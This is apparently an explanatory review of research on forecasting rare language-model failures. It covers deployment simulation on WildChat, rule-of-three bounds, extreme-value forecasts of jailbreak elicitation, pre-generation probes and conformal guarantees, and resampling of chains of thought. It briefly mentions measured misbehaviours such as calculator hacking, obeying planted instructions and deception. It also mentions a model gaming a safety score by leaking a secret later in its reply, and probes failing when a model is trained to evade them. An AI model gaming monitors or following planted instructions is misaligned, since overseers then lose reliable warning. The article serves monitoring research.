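Only the developer has the private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat this work with the same data. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misaligned behavior with those in private data.

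The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues report that estimates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although nobody was using GPT-5.1 when the conversations took place. An auditor could therefore use WildChat to find roughly which failures are common. It is less reliable for judging which of two models misbehaves more, a comparison it got right 63.9% of the time.

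Outsiders usually have to grade without the full chain of thought. In Sheahan and Carroll's data, doing so raised the average error on misconduct from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, a small increase overall but a large one for behaviours such as concealing uncertainty. The old conversations are a bigger problem, since about two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting. For the six behaviours most closely connected with tools and long tasks, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

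WildChat allows comparisons between companies, which can't share their customers' conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models they could compare, the resulting ranking was almost identical to one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may provide some information about dangerous behaviour, or that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults. GPT-5.4 is also an OpenAI model that was judging OpenAI's products, and the repeat with a different judge used another OpenAI model.

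### Behaviours too rare for the sample

Suppose a grader finds no cases of some behaviour in 100,000 simulated replies. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding no cases in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a behaviour never appears in a test of n replies, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 100,000 replies, the bound is about 3 in 100,000, so a service that answers a billion messages could still produce about 30,000 cases. The rule assumes that the replies are a random sample of real use and that the grader misses nothing. If the grader catches only half of all cases, the bound doubles to about 6 in 100,000.

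OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Measuring a rare behaviour takes far more runs than ruling out a common one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million runs. Fortunately, failures often cluster. When the researchers gave gpt-oss-20b thousands of variants of a school maths problem about juggling balls, about 82% of its errors came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one of these errors, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

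A tester who finds such a cluster can sample it heavily and correct for that afterwards, which is called importance sampling. If a fraction appears in 1% of ordinary problems and the tester uses it in 50%, each failure on those problems counts as one fiftieth of a failure. Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs this way, though in one setting the reduction was less than fourfold. They could do this because they had a list of every possible variant of the problem, which nobody has for the things people type into ChatGPT.

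Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the rates of rare behaviours in stages. They generate random prompts, keep the fraction that produces the most extreme replies, create variations that produce replies at least as extreme, and repeat. If they keep a tenth each time and 20 of 100 prompts reach the target after three rounds, the estimated rate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The method requires only a model's replies. With as few as 200 runs, they used it to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. The prompts are mathematically generated strings of tokens. The resulting rates are useful for comparing models, but the researchers warn against treating them as rates in real use.

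### Extrapolating from near misses

Another approach is to measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, and to extrapolate from the closest. A prompt that produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 runs will look safe in an ordinary test, but it is more worrying than one that does so once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the rate at which the behaviour would occur over an unlimited number of runs on that prompt.

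They first convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score higher than ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers estimate a, which is negative, and b from the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they look for the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

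ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))) turns the score back into a probability.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the worst prompt's elicitation probability by the same proportion. Suppose that probability is 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and then about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, even though none of the 1,000 tested prompts would have looked dangerous.

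The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, such as the highest flood in a century. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three known types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues argue that language models should follow this pattern, but this is an assumption, which they test by experiment.

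The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been off by far more than a factor of 50. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, which matters because underestimates give false reassurance.

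These probabilities were mostly for one fixed sentence, such as a particular statement of how to make chlorine gas, because the researchers could calculate its probability without sampling replies. A model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, but the probabilities were much higher and the forecasts extended to at most 10,000 prompts.

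Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful reply with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, using a method that requires the model's weights. They add a vector to the model's residual stream that makes it more willing to help with harmful requests, sample from this altered model, and use importance sampling to work out the original model's rate. They also found that innocent rewording can greatly change a prompt's risk. For one question about spreading xenophobia, it raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

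Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the risk from unseen prompts. This worked well, but the test was easy. They had reworded 309 questions 25 times each and split the rewordings at random into measured and unseen sets, so nearly every unseen prompt was a paraphrase of one they had already measured. The unseen set was also only a little over twice the size of the measured set, whereas a real deployment can involve millions of times more prompts than the test.

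Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets, and always drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the forecast can go wrong even within these limits. The line may curve beyond the measured scores. Or a type of prompt, such as a new jailbreak, may be too rare to appear in the test but still turn up in deployment, in which case the ten highest test scores contain no information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real WildChat prompts labeled "toxic", using the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. It underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested.

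To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model so that its worst failures fall on the line. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. But a model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in the reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. To check for this, they examined 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the retrained model leaked it in none.

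## What do activations reveal before the first word is written?

Deployment simulation forecasts how often a behaviour will occur across many conversations. An operator may also want a forecast for a single request, early enough to block the request, send it to a stronger model or have a person check the answer. A probe can make this forecast as soon as the model has processed the prompt.

Probes that run while a model is writing may give a warning too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) describes probes of this kind on a Mistral model. They detected 99% of the cases in which the model got stuck repeating itself, but gave no clear sign of the problem before the repetition began. A probe that runs before the first token avoids this delay, but it has less information.

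### How to build a probe

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) built a probe that predicts, before a model has written any of a program, whether the program will work. Di Cicco gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and ran the resulting programs against the benchmark's tests; 178 passed and 266 failed. The probe learns to predict these outcomes.

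For each task, Di Cicco also stored the activations at the last prompt token, 2,560 numbers per layer. The last token is the only prompt position whose activations can draw on the whole prompt. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) tested probes at every position on one set of multiple-choice questions. Probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than chance, and accuracy jumped near the last tokens.

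The probe itself is a logistic regression. If h is the list of activations, the predicted probability that the program will pass is

p̂ = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Software chooses w and b to minimise

−(1/M) Σ [yᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where M is the number of training tasks and yᵢ is 1 if program i passed and 0 if it failed. The last term penalises large weights. It matters because 2,560 weights can fit the labels of 355 training tasks perfectly, even if the labels are random. Labels can also be fractions between 0 and 1, as in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026), which suits behaviours that occur in only some rollouts.

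The best layer isn't known in advance, and reporting the best test score among several layers would overstate the probe's performance, since one layer will do well partly by luck. Di Cicco therefore split the tasks at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, chose the layer and the penalty using only the training tasks, and tested the chosen probe once. Over 50 such splits, the average AUROC was 0.881.

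A predictor using only prompt length scored 0.657, presumably because longer tasks tend to be harder. To check that the probe wasn't just measuring length, Di Cicco removed the part of each of the 2,560 numbers that a linear fit on length could predict. The probe's score fell only to 0.842.

That rules out length as the main explanation, but not topic or wording. A task about shortest paths through a network is probably harder than one about adding digits, and a program could learn this from the words alone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested such a program on LiveCodeBench, using weighted word counts (TF-IDF). For two small Qwen coding models, it scored about 0.85, compared with about 0.9 for a probe. For a third, a small DeepSeek model, it did slightly better than the probe. These scores aren't directly comparable with Di Cicco's, because the study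 used different models and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts passed. Still, the gap between 0.881 and 0.657 probably exaggerates how much the activations add to the text.

### Will the answer be right?

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, asked whether a probe trained on one kind of question also works on others. They used six open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and a probe that is even simpler than a logistic regression. They averaged the activations for questions that the model answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction, w. A new question's score is its position along that direction:

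score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. They found w from trivia questions and then tested it on new trivia and on five other kinds of question.

They compared the probe with two alternatives. One was a predictor that used only the question's text, which an OpenAI model had converted into 3,072 numbers. The other was the confidence that the model stated when asked. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

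| Questions | Probe | Text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On new trivia questions, the text-only predictor did slightly better than the probe on average, so access to the model's internals was not much use there. The probe did better on unfamiliar kinds of question. The text-only predictor had apparently learned which trivia topics each model was weak on, which doesn't help with arithmetic. It might well have caught up with retraining on each kind of question. There were also exceptions to the averages. For example, the largest model's stated confidence predicted its success at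 arithmetic better than the probe did (0.91 against 0.84).

The probe seems to measure how familiar the model is with the subject. When Mistral 7B gave birth years, its highest-scoring correct answers were for Darwin and Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth it placed ten years too late. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" had very low scores. A model can be familiar with Milne and still get his birth year wrong, so this kind of signal will always miss some errors.

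When Ashok and May tried to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, their accuracy was much worse, close to chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had avoided multiple-choice questions because a model can get them right by guessing. Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference.

The trivia probe worked on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" but failed on GSM8K, where the problems take several steps. Activations do contain information about success in mathematics, because probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well on other GSM8K problems. Probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained directly on maths questions scored between 0.68 and 0.85 for three Qwen models, and beat both prompt length and word counts in five of six comparisons. A developer therefore needs labelled examples of the kind of task the model will face, and cannot assume that a general "correctness"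 signal will carry over.

A probe does not need many examples. The method in *No Answer Needed* worked fairly well with only 160 trivia questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from the full set of 48,540.

### Difficulty for people and for models

A probe that predicts a model's success might only have learned what people find hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this on about 4,000 problems from an American school mathematics competition, using records of students' answers to measure how hard each problem is for people. They trained one set of probes to predict human difficulty and another to predict how often the model succeeded.

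The probes ranked problems more accurately by human difficulty (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than by the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Part of this gap is probably due to noisy labels, because the human scores draw on large numbers of students, while the success rates for gpt-oss-20b come from only five runs per problem.

The probe's forecast of the model's success still predicted gpt-oss-20b's failures better than the human ratings did. When the researchers raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, the correlation between the probe's predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The model still wrote longer chains of thought for problems that people find hard, including ones it could solve reliably, so a long chain of thought is a poor sign that the model is about to fail.

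Longer reasoning also made success harder to predict. These are the results for gpt-oss-20b on maths questions, where it counts as right if the most common of its five answers is correct:

| Reasoning effort | Share correct | Linear probe | Small neural network | Word counts | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
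| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still present at high effort but no longer lies along a single direction, since a small neural network recovered most of the lost predictive performance. That explanation is incomplete, because the same kind of network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates on the competition problems. Word counts and prompt length also became less predictive at higher effort, and changes in the model's activations can't have caused that. The failures that remain at high effort may depend more on bad luck in sampling, which would lower the noise ceiling for every method.

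Even an imperfect forecast can save money. The researchers trained a probe for each of five options, which were two small models and gpt-oss-20b at its three effort levels. For each question, they chose the option with the highest value of

p̂ − λc

where p̂ is the predicted chance of success, c is the option's cost and λ sets how much cost matters. On a benchmark called MATH, this matched the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high effort for about 70% less. On GSM8K, it chose a small maths model that got 94.5% right for $0.34, when high effort got 94.4% right for $2.40. Errors in the forecast do little harm here, because the worst outcome is usually an unnecessary expense or one more wrong answer. But each probe requires its own model to process the prompt first, and the main cost figures include only output.

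### Length, content, refusals and format

Unlike correctness, which depends on facts outside the model, many behaviours depend only on the text the model will write. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small neural networks, to predict several of these behaviours from the model's activations on the prompt: the length of the response, the number of steps in a solution, the animal that appears in a story, and the option the model chooses after explaining its reasoning. For chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones. Predictions of animals and answers clearly beat random guessing, and the probes still worked, though less well, on datasets they had not been trained on.

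Random guessing is easy to beat when the prompt itself indicates the outcome. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a question about a capital city. The stories are a better test. Given an opening sentence about a car named Dependable, one model introduced a parrot, which the prompt doesn't mention. But a program that saw only the text might still learn which openings tend to lead to which animals. Dong and colleagues also set the models to always choose the most probable token, so each prompt had only one outcome. They leave open how well the probes would work with ordinary random sampling.

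Withholding a forecast is often more useful than guessing. In Ashok and May's work with Llama 3.1 8B, the probe made a forecast only when its probability passed a threshold. They chose the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of forecasts were right on a validation set.

The jailbreak test mixed harmless requests with malicious ones that use tricks to get past a model's safeguards, and the model was told to refuse the malicious ones. For 83% of prompts, the probe forecast whether the model would refuse, and over 90% of those forecasts were correct. This is a strong result, but a probe that only recognised malicious wording would also do well on this mixture. The most important cases are malicious requests that the model will answer, and we can't tell from the overall accuracy how many of these the probe predicted correctly.

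Other behaviours were harder to predict. When the model had to decide whether a question was answerable, the probe made a forecast for 44% of prompts in one dataset and about 15% in another. It could also predict some failures to follow a required format. For JSON, a structured data format, it made forecasts on only two of three datasets, and its accuracy fell as low as 84%, below the 90% target. Probes also tended to do worse on longer outputs.

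### What a conformal guarantee promises

Ashok and May based their thresholds on conformal prediction, a statistical method that can guarantee how often a forecast will be right. It requires a calibration set of n prompts whose outcomes are known but which played no part in training the probe. For each one, the forecaster calculates

s = 1 − (the probability that the probe gave to what actually happened)

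so a bad forecast gets a high score. The forecaster then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new prompt, the forecast is the set of all outcomes that score no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration prompts and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. In general,

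P(the actual outcome is in the forecast set) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even for a useless probe, which will include both "refuse" and "comply" for most prompts. Including both is always right but doesn't help predict which one will happen.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all prompts, so the error rate can be higher when the forecast names a single outcome. Suppose a probe gives both possible outcomes for 500 of 1,000 prompts and a single outcome for the other 500, of which 400 are right. The forecast includes the true outcome in 900 of 1,000 cases, which meets the 90% guarantee, but one in five of the single-outcome forecasts an operator might act on is wrong.

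Ashok and May say their confident forecasts have a provable guarantee, but their thresholds don't follow the standard rule above. They chose each threshold by measuring accuracy among the confident forecasts on the validation set, a method the standard theorem does not directly cover. The measured accuracy is useful, but it can overestimate accuracy on new data because they picked the threshold on the same data. The 84% accuracy on JSON shows that setting a 90% target on past data does not guarantee at least 90% accuracy on new data.

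Even the standard guarantee no longer holds when new prompts differ from the calibration set. It requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new prompts is equally likely. A new jailbreak spreading online violates this condition, and so does a change in who uses the product. A model update also violates it, because it changes how prompts relate to outcomes. The probe will still give confident forecasts in all these cases, so operators need to keep labelling recent prompts to check whether the error rate has changed.

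Ashok and May tried to save computation by skipping the model's chain of thought whenever a probe was confident about the final answer. Probes trained on data from the same dataset they were tested on cut computation by 65% on average and never reduced accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points. Probes trained on other datasets cut computation by 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average. The second test covered fewer kinds of task, so the comparison isn't exact, but the results suggest that probes don't necessarily become less confident on unfamiliar material.

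### Forecasting the activations of the answer

An operator who wants to watch for 50 behaviours with ordinary probes needs labelled examples and a separate probe for each. A method from He and Jiralerspong instead forecasts the activations of the answer itself, so one forecast could serve many probes.

Researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B four times on each of 500,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For each answer, they averaged the activations at one middle layer over all the tokens, which gave a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained four kinds of second model, called metamodels, to predict these numbers from the prompt's activations. Two of them, a linear formula and a neural network, predict only the average over repeated runs. A Gaussian model adds a bell-shaped spread around the neural network's prediction. A flow model learns to turn random noise into plausible answer activations,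 so it can represent more complicated spreads.

The researchers measured the average forecasts with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecast) / (squared error of always guessing the overall average)

On new prompts from the same collection, the neural network reached 0.87 and the linear formula 0.78. On the odd prompts in WeirdChat, which the metamodels had not seen in training, the scores were 0.73 and 0.61. The linear formula did best with few training prompts but stopped improving much earlier as more were added.

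The metamodel's R² of 0.87 doesn't mean that it can predict 87% of what matters, because averaged activations probably reflect the answer's language, topic and format, most of which are obvious from the prompt. A rare but dangerous sentence might barely change the average.

The forecasts of spread were less reliable. The Gaussian model ranked familiar prompts well by how much their answers varied, with a correlation of 0.83, but it overestimated the average variance by about 50%. On WeirdChat, the correlation fell to 0.61 and the estimated variance was almost twice the actual variance.

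To test whether the forecasts help predict behaviour, He and Jiralerspong trained probes on the activations of real answers and applied them to the forecast activations. They tested four groups of behaviour, including safety failures and deception, on prompts they had kept out of training. The neural network's forecasts predicted behaviour better than a probe on the prompt's own activations in all four groups, though some gains were small. Forecasting the spread didn't consistently improve on forecasting the average. That is disappointing, because rare behaviours occur in unusual answers, where information about the spread should help most. The test prompts came from WeirdChat, so the results are weak evidence about behaviours that are rare in ordinary use.

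The metamodels also worked with activations from a different model. The neural network forecast Qwen3.5's average answer activations with an R² of 0.81 from Qwen2.5-7B's activations on the prompt, compared with 0.86 from Qwen3.5's own. For Gemma 4, a Google model, the scores were 0.82 and 0.85. Forecasts of the spread of Gemma 4's answer activations were poor with either source. An auditor could therefore use a model that needs less compute to make rough forecasts about one that needs more, but would still need the second model's activations for training.

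### False alarms for rare behaviours

Suppose a behaviour occurs on one prompt in 10,000, and a probe detects 95% of these prompts while raising a false alarm on 1% of the others. Among a million prompts, the results would be as follows:

| | Prompts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour occurs | 100 | 95 |
| Behaviour does not occur | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, or 0.94%. If r is the rate of the behaviour, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

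dr / [dr + f(1 − r)]

When r is very small, the share of alarms that are true depends mostly on how the false-alarm rate f compares with r. For half of the alarms to be true, f would have to be just under 0.01%, about a hundred times lower than in the example. By the rule of three, a tester would need to run the probe on about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to confirm a rate that low.

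This imaginary probe would have an AUROC of at least about 0.97, higher than any real probe described above. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare a behaviour is, so it doesn't reveal the problem. He and Jiralerspong therefore also report a measure that accounts for the share of alarms that are true.

The same probe could be useful for choosing which requests to check further, even if it is too inaccurate to justify blocking them. Blocking would turn away about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful outcomes. The operator could instead send flagged prompts to a slower check that uses more resources. That check would examine only about 1% of traffic, in which the behaviour is about 94 times as common as in traffic overall. If it had the same error rates as the probe and made its mistakes independently, about 47% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The real figure would be lower because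 both checks would probably make mistakes on the same odd prompts.

### Does a probe read a plan or the prompt?

Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan part of their responses in advance. A simpler explanation is that a probe has detected a feature of the prompt that correlates with the outcome. For example, if a user asks for ten rivers, a probe could predict a long answer by detecting the number ten, even if the model has not represented the length of its answer.

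Before the first word is written, everything in the activations comes from the prompt and the model's weights, so a probe's success alone doesn't show whether the signal is specific to the model or whether the model uses it. Repeating the run doesn't help, because every run starts from essentially the same activations.

Comparing a probe with a text-only predictor is a good start, but a stricter test is to compare it with a predictor that uses another model's activations. These also contain a sophisticated summary of the prompt, but not the first model's plan. By this standard, most of what He and Jiralerspong can forecast about an answer is not specific to the model that writes it. The results on model-specific difficulty are better evidence of an internal signal, because the probe predicted gpt-oss-20b's failures better than human ratings of the same problems did. However, a signal that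 the model will probably fail does not show that it has planned its answer.

Researchers can also track a signal as the model writes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports on probes that distinguish positive from negative film reviews, a property of the prompt rather than the answer. Their accuracy fell from 85–87% at the end of the prompt to about 74–77% by the twentieth token of the answer. In Dong and colleagues' stories, by contrast, the animal was easy to predict at the start, harder in the middle, and easier again just before the model named it. This pattern is consistent with the model planning the animal in advance, but it would also appear if the text written so far gradually narrowed down which animal could come next.

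A badly designed probe can also use information from outside the activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives its probe both the activations before an answer and a representation of the possible answers, and warns against confusing the two. Giving the probe activations from an unrelated prompt would show how well it can predict from the possible answers alone.

The most direct test is to change the supposed plan inside the model and see whether the answer changes to match. Dong and colleagues did not do this, and they say the causal role of their signals remains open. An operator can use a probe without knowing whether the signals it reads cause the answer, as long as new prompts resemble the ones it was trained on. But a probe that relies on wording may miss the same request in different words, and any probe can fail once someone trains or prompts the model to evade it.

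## When during reasoning does the outcome become predictable?

Probes run before the first token became less accurate when gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, perhaps because the outcome depended partly on what the model happened to write. A forecaster can instead read the reasoning as it appears, but how long they have to wait varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

### Cutting the chain of thought and running it again

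Resampling is the most direct way to find when an outcome becomes predictable. Researchers cut off a finished response after its first sentence, have the model complete it many times, and count how often the behaviour occurs. They repeat this for each later sentence, then plot the counts to show how the behaviour rate changed as the model wrote.

If p is the prompt and r₁ … rₖ are the first k sentences of the response, the height of the curve is

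vₖ = rate(p + r₁ … rₖ)

The curve starts at v₀, the rate at which the prompt ordinarily produces the behaviour, and ends at 0 or 1, because a complete response either shows the behaviour or doesn't. The outcome becomes predictable once the curve settles near 0 or 1.

Let vₖ be the probability of the outcome given the first k sentences. Averaged over every sentence the model might write next, vₖ₊₁ equals vₖ, so nobody can know in advance that the curve is about to rise. The best expected Brier score, which is the average of vₖ(1 − vₖ), never gets worse as the text gets longer (lower is better). Suppose half of a model's openings lead to compliance 70% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Before the first word, the compliance rate is 55% and the best expected score is 0.248. Seeing the opening lowers that score to 0.225, which removes about 9% of the unavoidable error.

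Kortukov and colleagues took ten responses per prompt from four open reasoning models, cut each one after every sentence, and sampled ten completions from each cut. In one refusal test, a response from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B began "Okay, so I need to" and another began "Alright, so I need to". The first opening led to compliance in 70% of completions and the second in 40%.

The example is striking, but it is weak evidence because it rests on only ten completions per opening, with seven complying after one and four after the other. If both openings led to compliance 55% of the time, a gap at least this large would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The researchers say that small differences in wording often have large effects, which is plausible, but measuring such an effect well would take hundreds of completions per opening. Sentences in which the model weighed its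 options also often moved the curve, as one would expect.

The six behaviours also included obeying instructions planted in a document. On the 23% to 88% of prompts with mixed outcomes, the model in effect decides while it reasons. On the other prompts, all ten responses had the same outcome. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that the model had decided on these before it began reasoning, and they compare the reasoning to a rationalisation.

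Agreement across runs doesn't show that the reasoning is unnecessary. If a model multiplies 17 by 24 correctly in all ten runs, its answer is predictable, but it may still need the written working to get there. Testing whether the reasoning matters requires removing or altering it.

Resampling also takes too much compute for live use, since a response with 100 sentences needs 1,000 completions. Resampling is more useful for investigating a bad outcome afterwards, or for labelling data to train a faster method.

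### Reading the model's tendency from its activations

Kortukov and colleagues used their curves to train a linear probe. The probe takes the residual stream at one middle layer at the end of each sentence and predicts the behaviour rate that resampling gave there. For each behaviour, they used 100 prompts for training and 100 others for testing.

The probes predicted whether the rate was above or below 50% with 64% to 91% accuracy, and exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. High accuracy can be easy to reach when a behaviour is rare. gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in only about 8% of runs, so always predicting "unlikely" would be right on most of those prompts. The scored sentences also include sentences from the final answer, where the behaviour is already visible, so accuracy early in the reasoning is probably lower.

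The size of the errors is better evidence. The average gap between predicted and measured rates was about 0.1 to 0.2 for the three behaviours with free-form answers and 0.2 to 0.3 for the three multiple-choice ones, clearly better than always guessing the dataset's average rate. Some of the error is noise in the labels, since a rate estimated from ten completions is off by about 0.12 on average when the true rate is 50%. On the most uncertain prompts, the probes for refusal, planted instructions and siding with the user may therefore be nearly as accurate as the labels allow.

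Probes for monitoring and steering models are often trained on finished answers, and Kortukov and colleagues found that such probes predict behaviour poorly in advance. They compared their own probe with an otherwise identical one trained only on activations from final answers. Their probe predicted better during the reasoning, but its lead narrowed towards the end, and the two did about equally well on the answers themselves. They conclude that models have *detection features*, which represent behaviour already in the text, and separate *prediction features*, which represent what the model is likely to do.

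Part of this result may simply reflect the second probe's training data, which included no activations from the middle of a chain of thought. Probes often do worse on data unlike what they were trained on. Either way, a probe trained on finished answers is a poor choice for early warning.

The researchers then used the forecasts to control the model. At each step the model proposed several next sentences, a small neural network scored them from their activations, and software kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted rate. In the refusal test, the DeepSeek model's compliance fell from 70% to 29% when the software selected against compliance, and rose to 90% when it selected for it. Random forecasts would not have produced these changes. The effect was much smaller in some other cases. For example, the rate at which Qwen3-14B followed planted instructions fell only from 79% to 73%.

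### How early is success at mathematics visible?

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports that a probe can predict after four reasoning tokens whether a model will solve a maths problem. The study used two models with 8 billion parameters and 1,500 problems, half easy and half hard. A probe on the last layer reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens. A baseline using the length of the text so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token reached 0.59 after eight tokens.

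Much of that early signal probably comes from the difficulty of the problem. Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a forecaster who knew only which group a problem came from would score about 0.77. But after four tokens, the probe also scored well above chance within each group, with 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. By 32 tokens, these scores had risen to 0.84 and 0.76.

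David did not compare these scores with those of a probe on the prompt alone, so the four tokens may have added nothing to what the activations already contained before the model began to write. The study also stopped every run at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 runs reached that limit. Some failures may be solutions cut off at the limit, in which case the probe was partly predicting length.

Across the whole set, the probe seemed to get worse later in the reasoning. David attributes this to easy problems finishing early, which leaves mostly hard ones in the test after a few hundred tokens. The probe was never as good on those. Studies that plot accuracy against reasoning length have to allow for this, because a change in the sample may look like a change in the model.

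### Training a copy of the model to read its reasoning

Levy and colleagues studied what can be learned about other runs from one finished run. They trained a *Behaviour Forecaster*, a second model that reads the finished run's prompt, reasoning and answer and makes one of two forecasts.

One forecast is rerun consistency, the chance that the model would give the same answer again. If c of n runs on a prompt gave the answer in question, the training label is

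(c − 1) / (n − 1)

so an answer that appeared in seven of ten runs gets 6/9, or 0.67, and an answer that appeared once gets zero. The other forecast is counterfactual sensitivity, which is how much the answer depends on one part of the prompt, such as a single piece of evidence. The researchers delete that part and run the model ten more times. If the answer's share of runs falls from c to c′, the label is

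(c − c′) / c

with negative values counted as zero. If every run gave the answer before and only two in ten do afterwards, the label is 0.8. They used only prompts on which at least 70% of the original runs agreed, so that ordinary randomness wouldn't look like an effect of the deletion.

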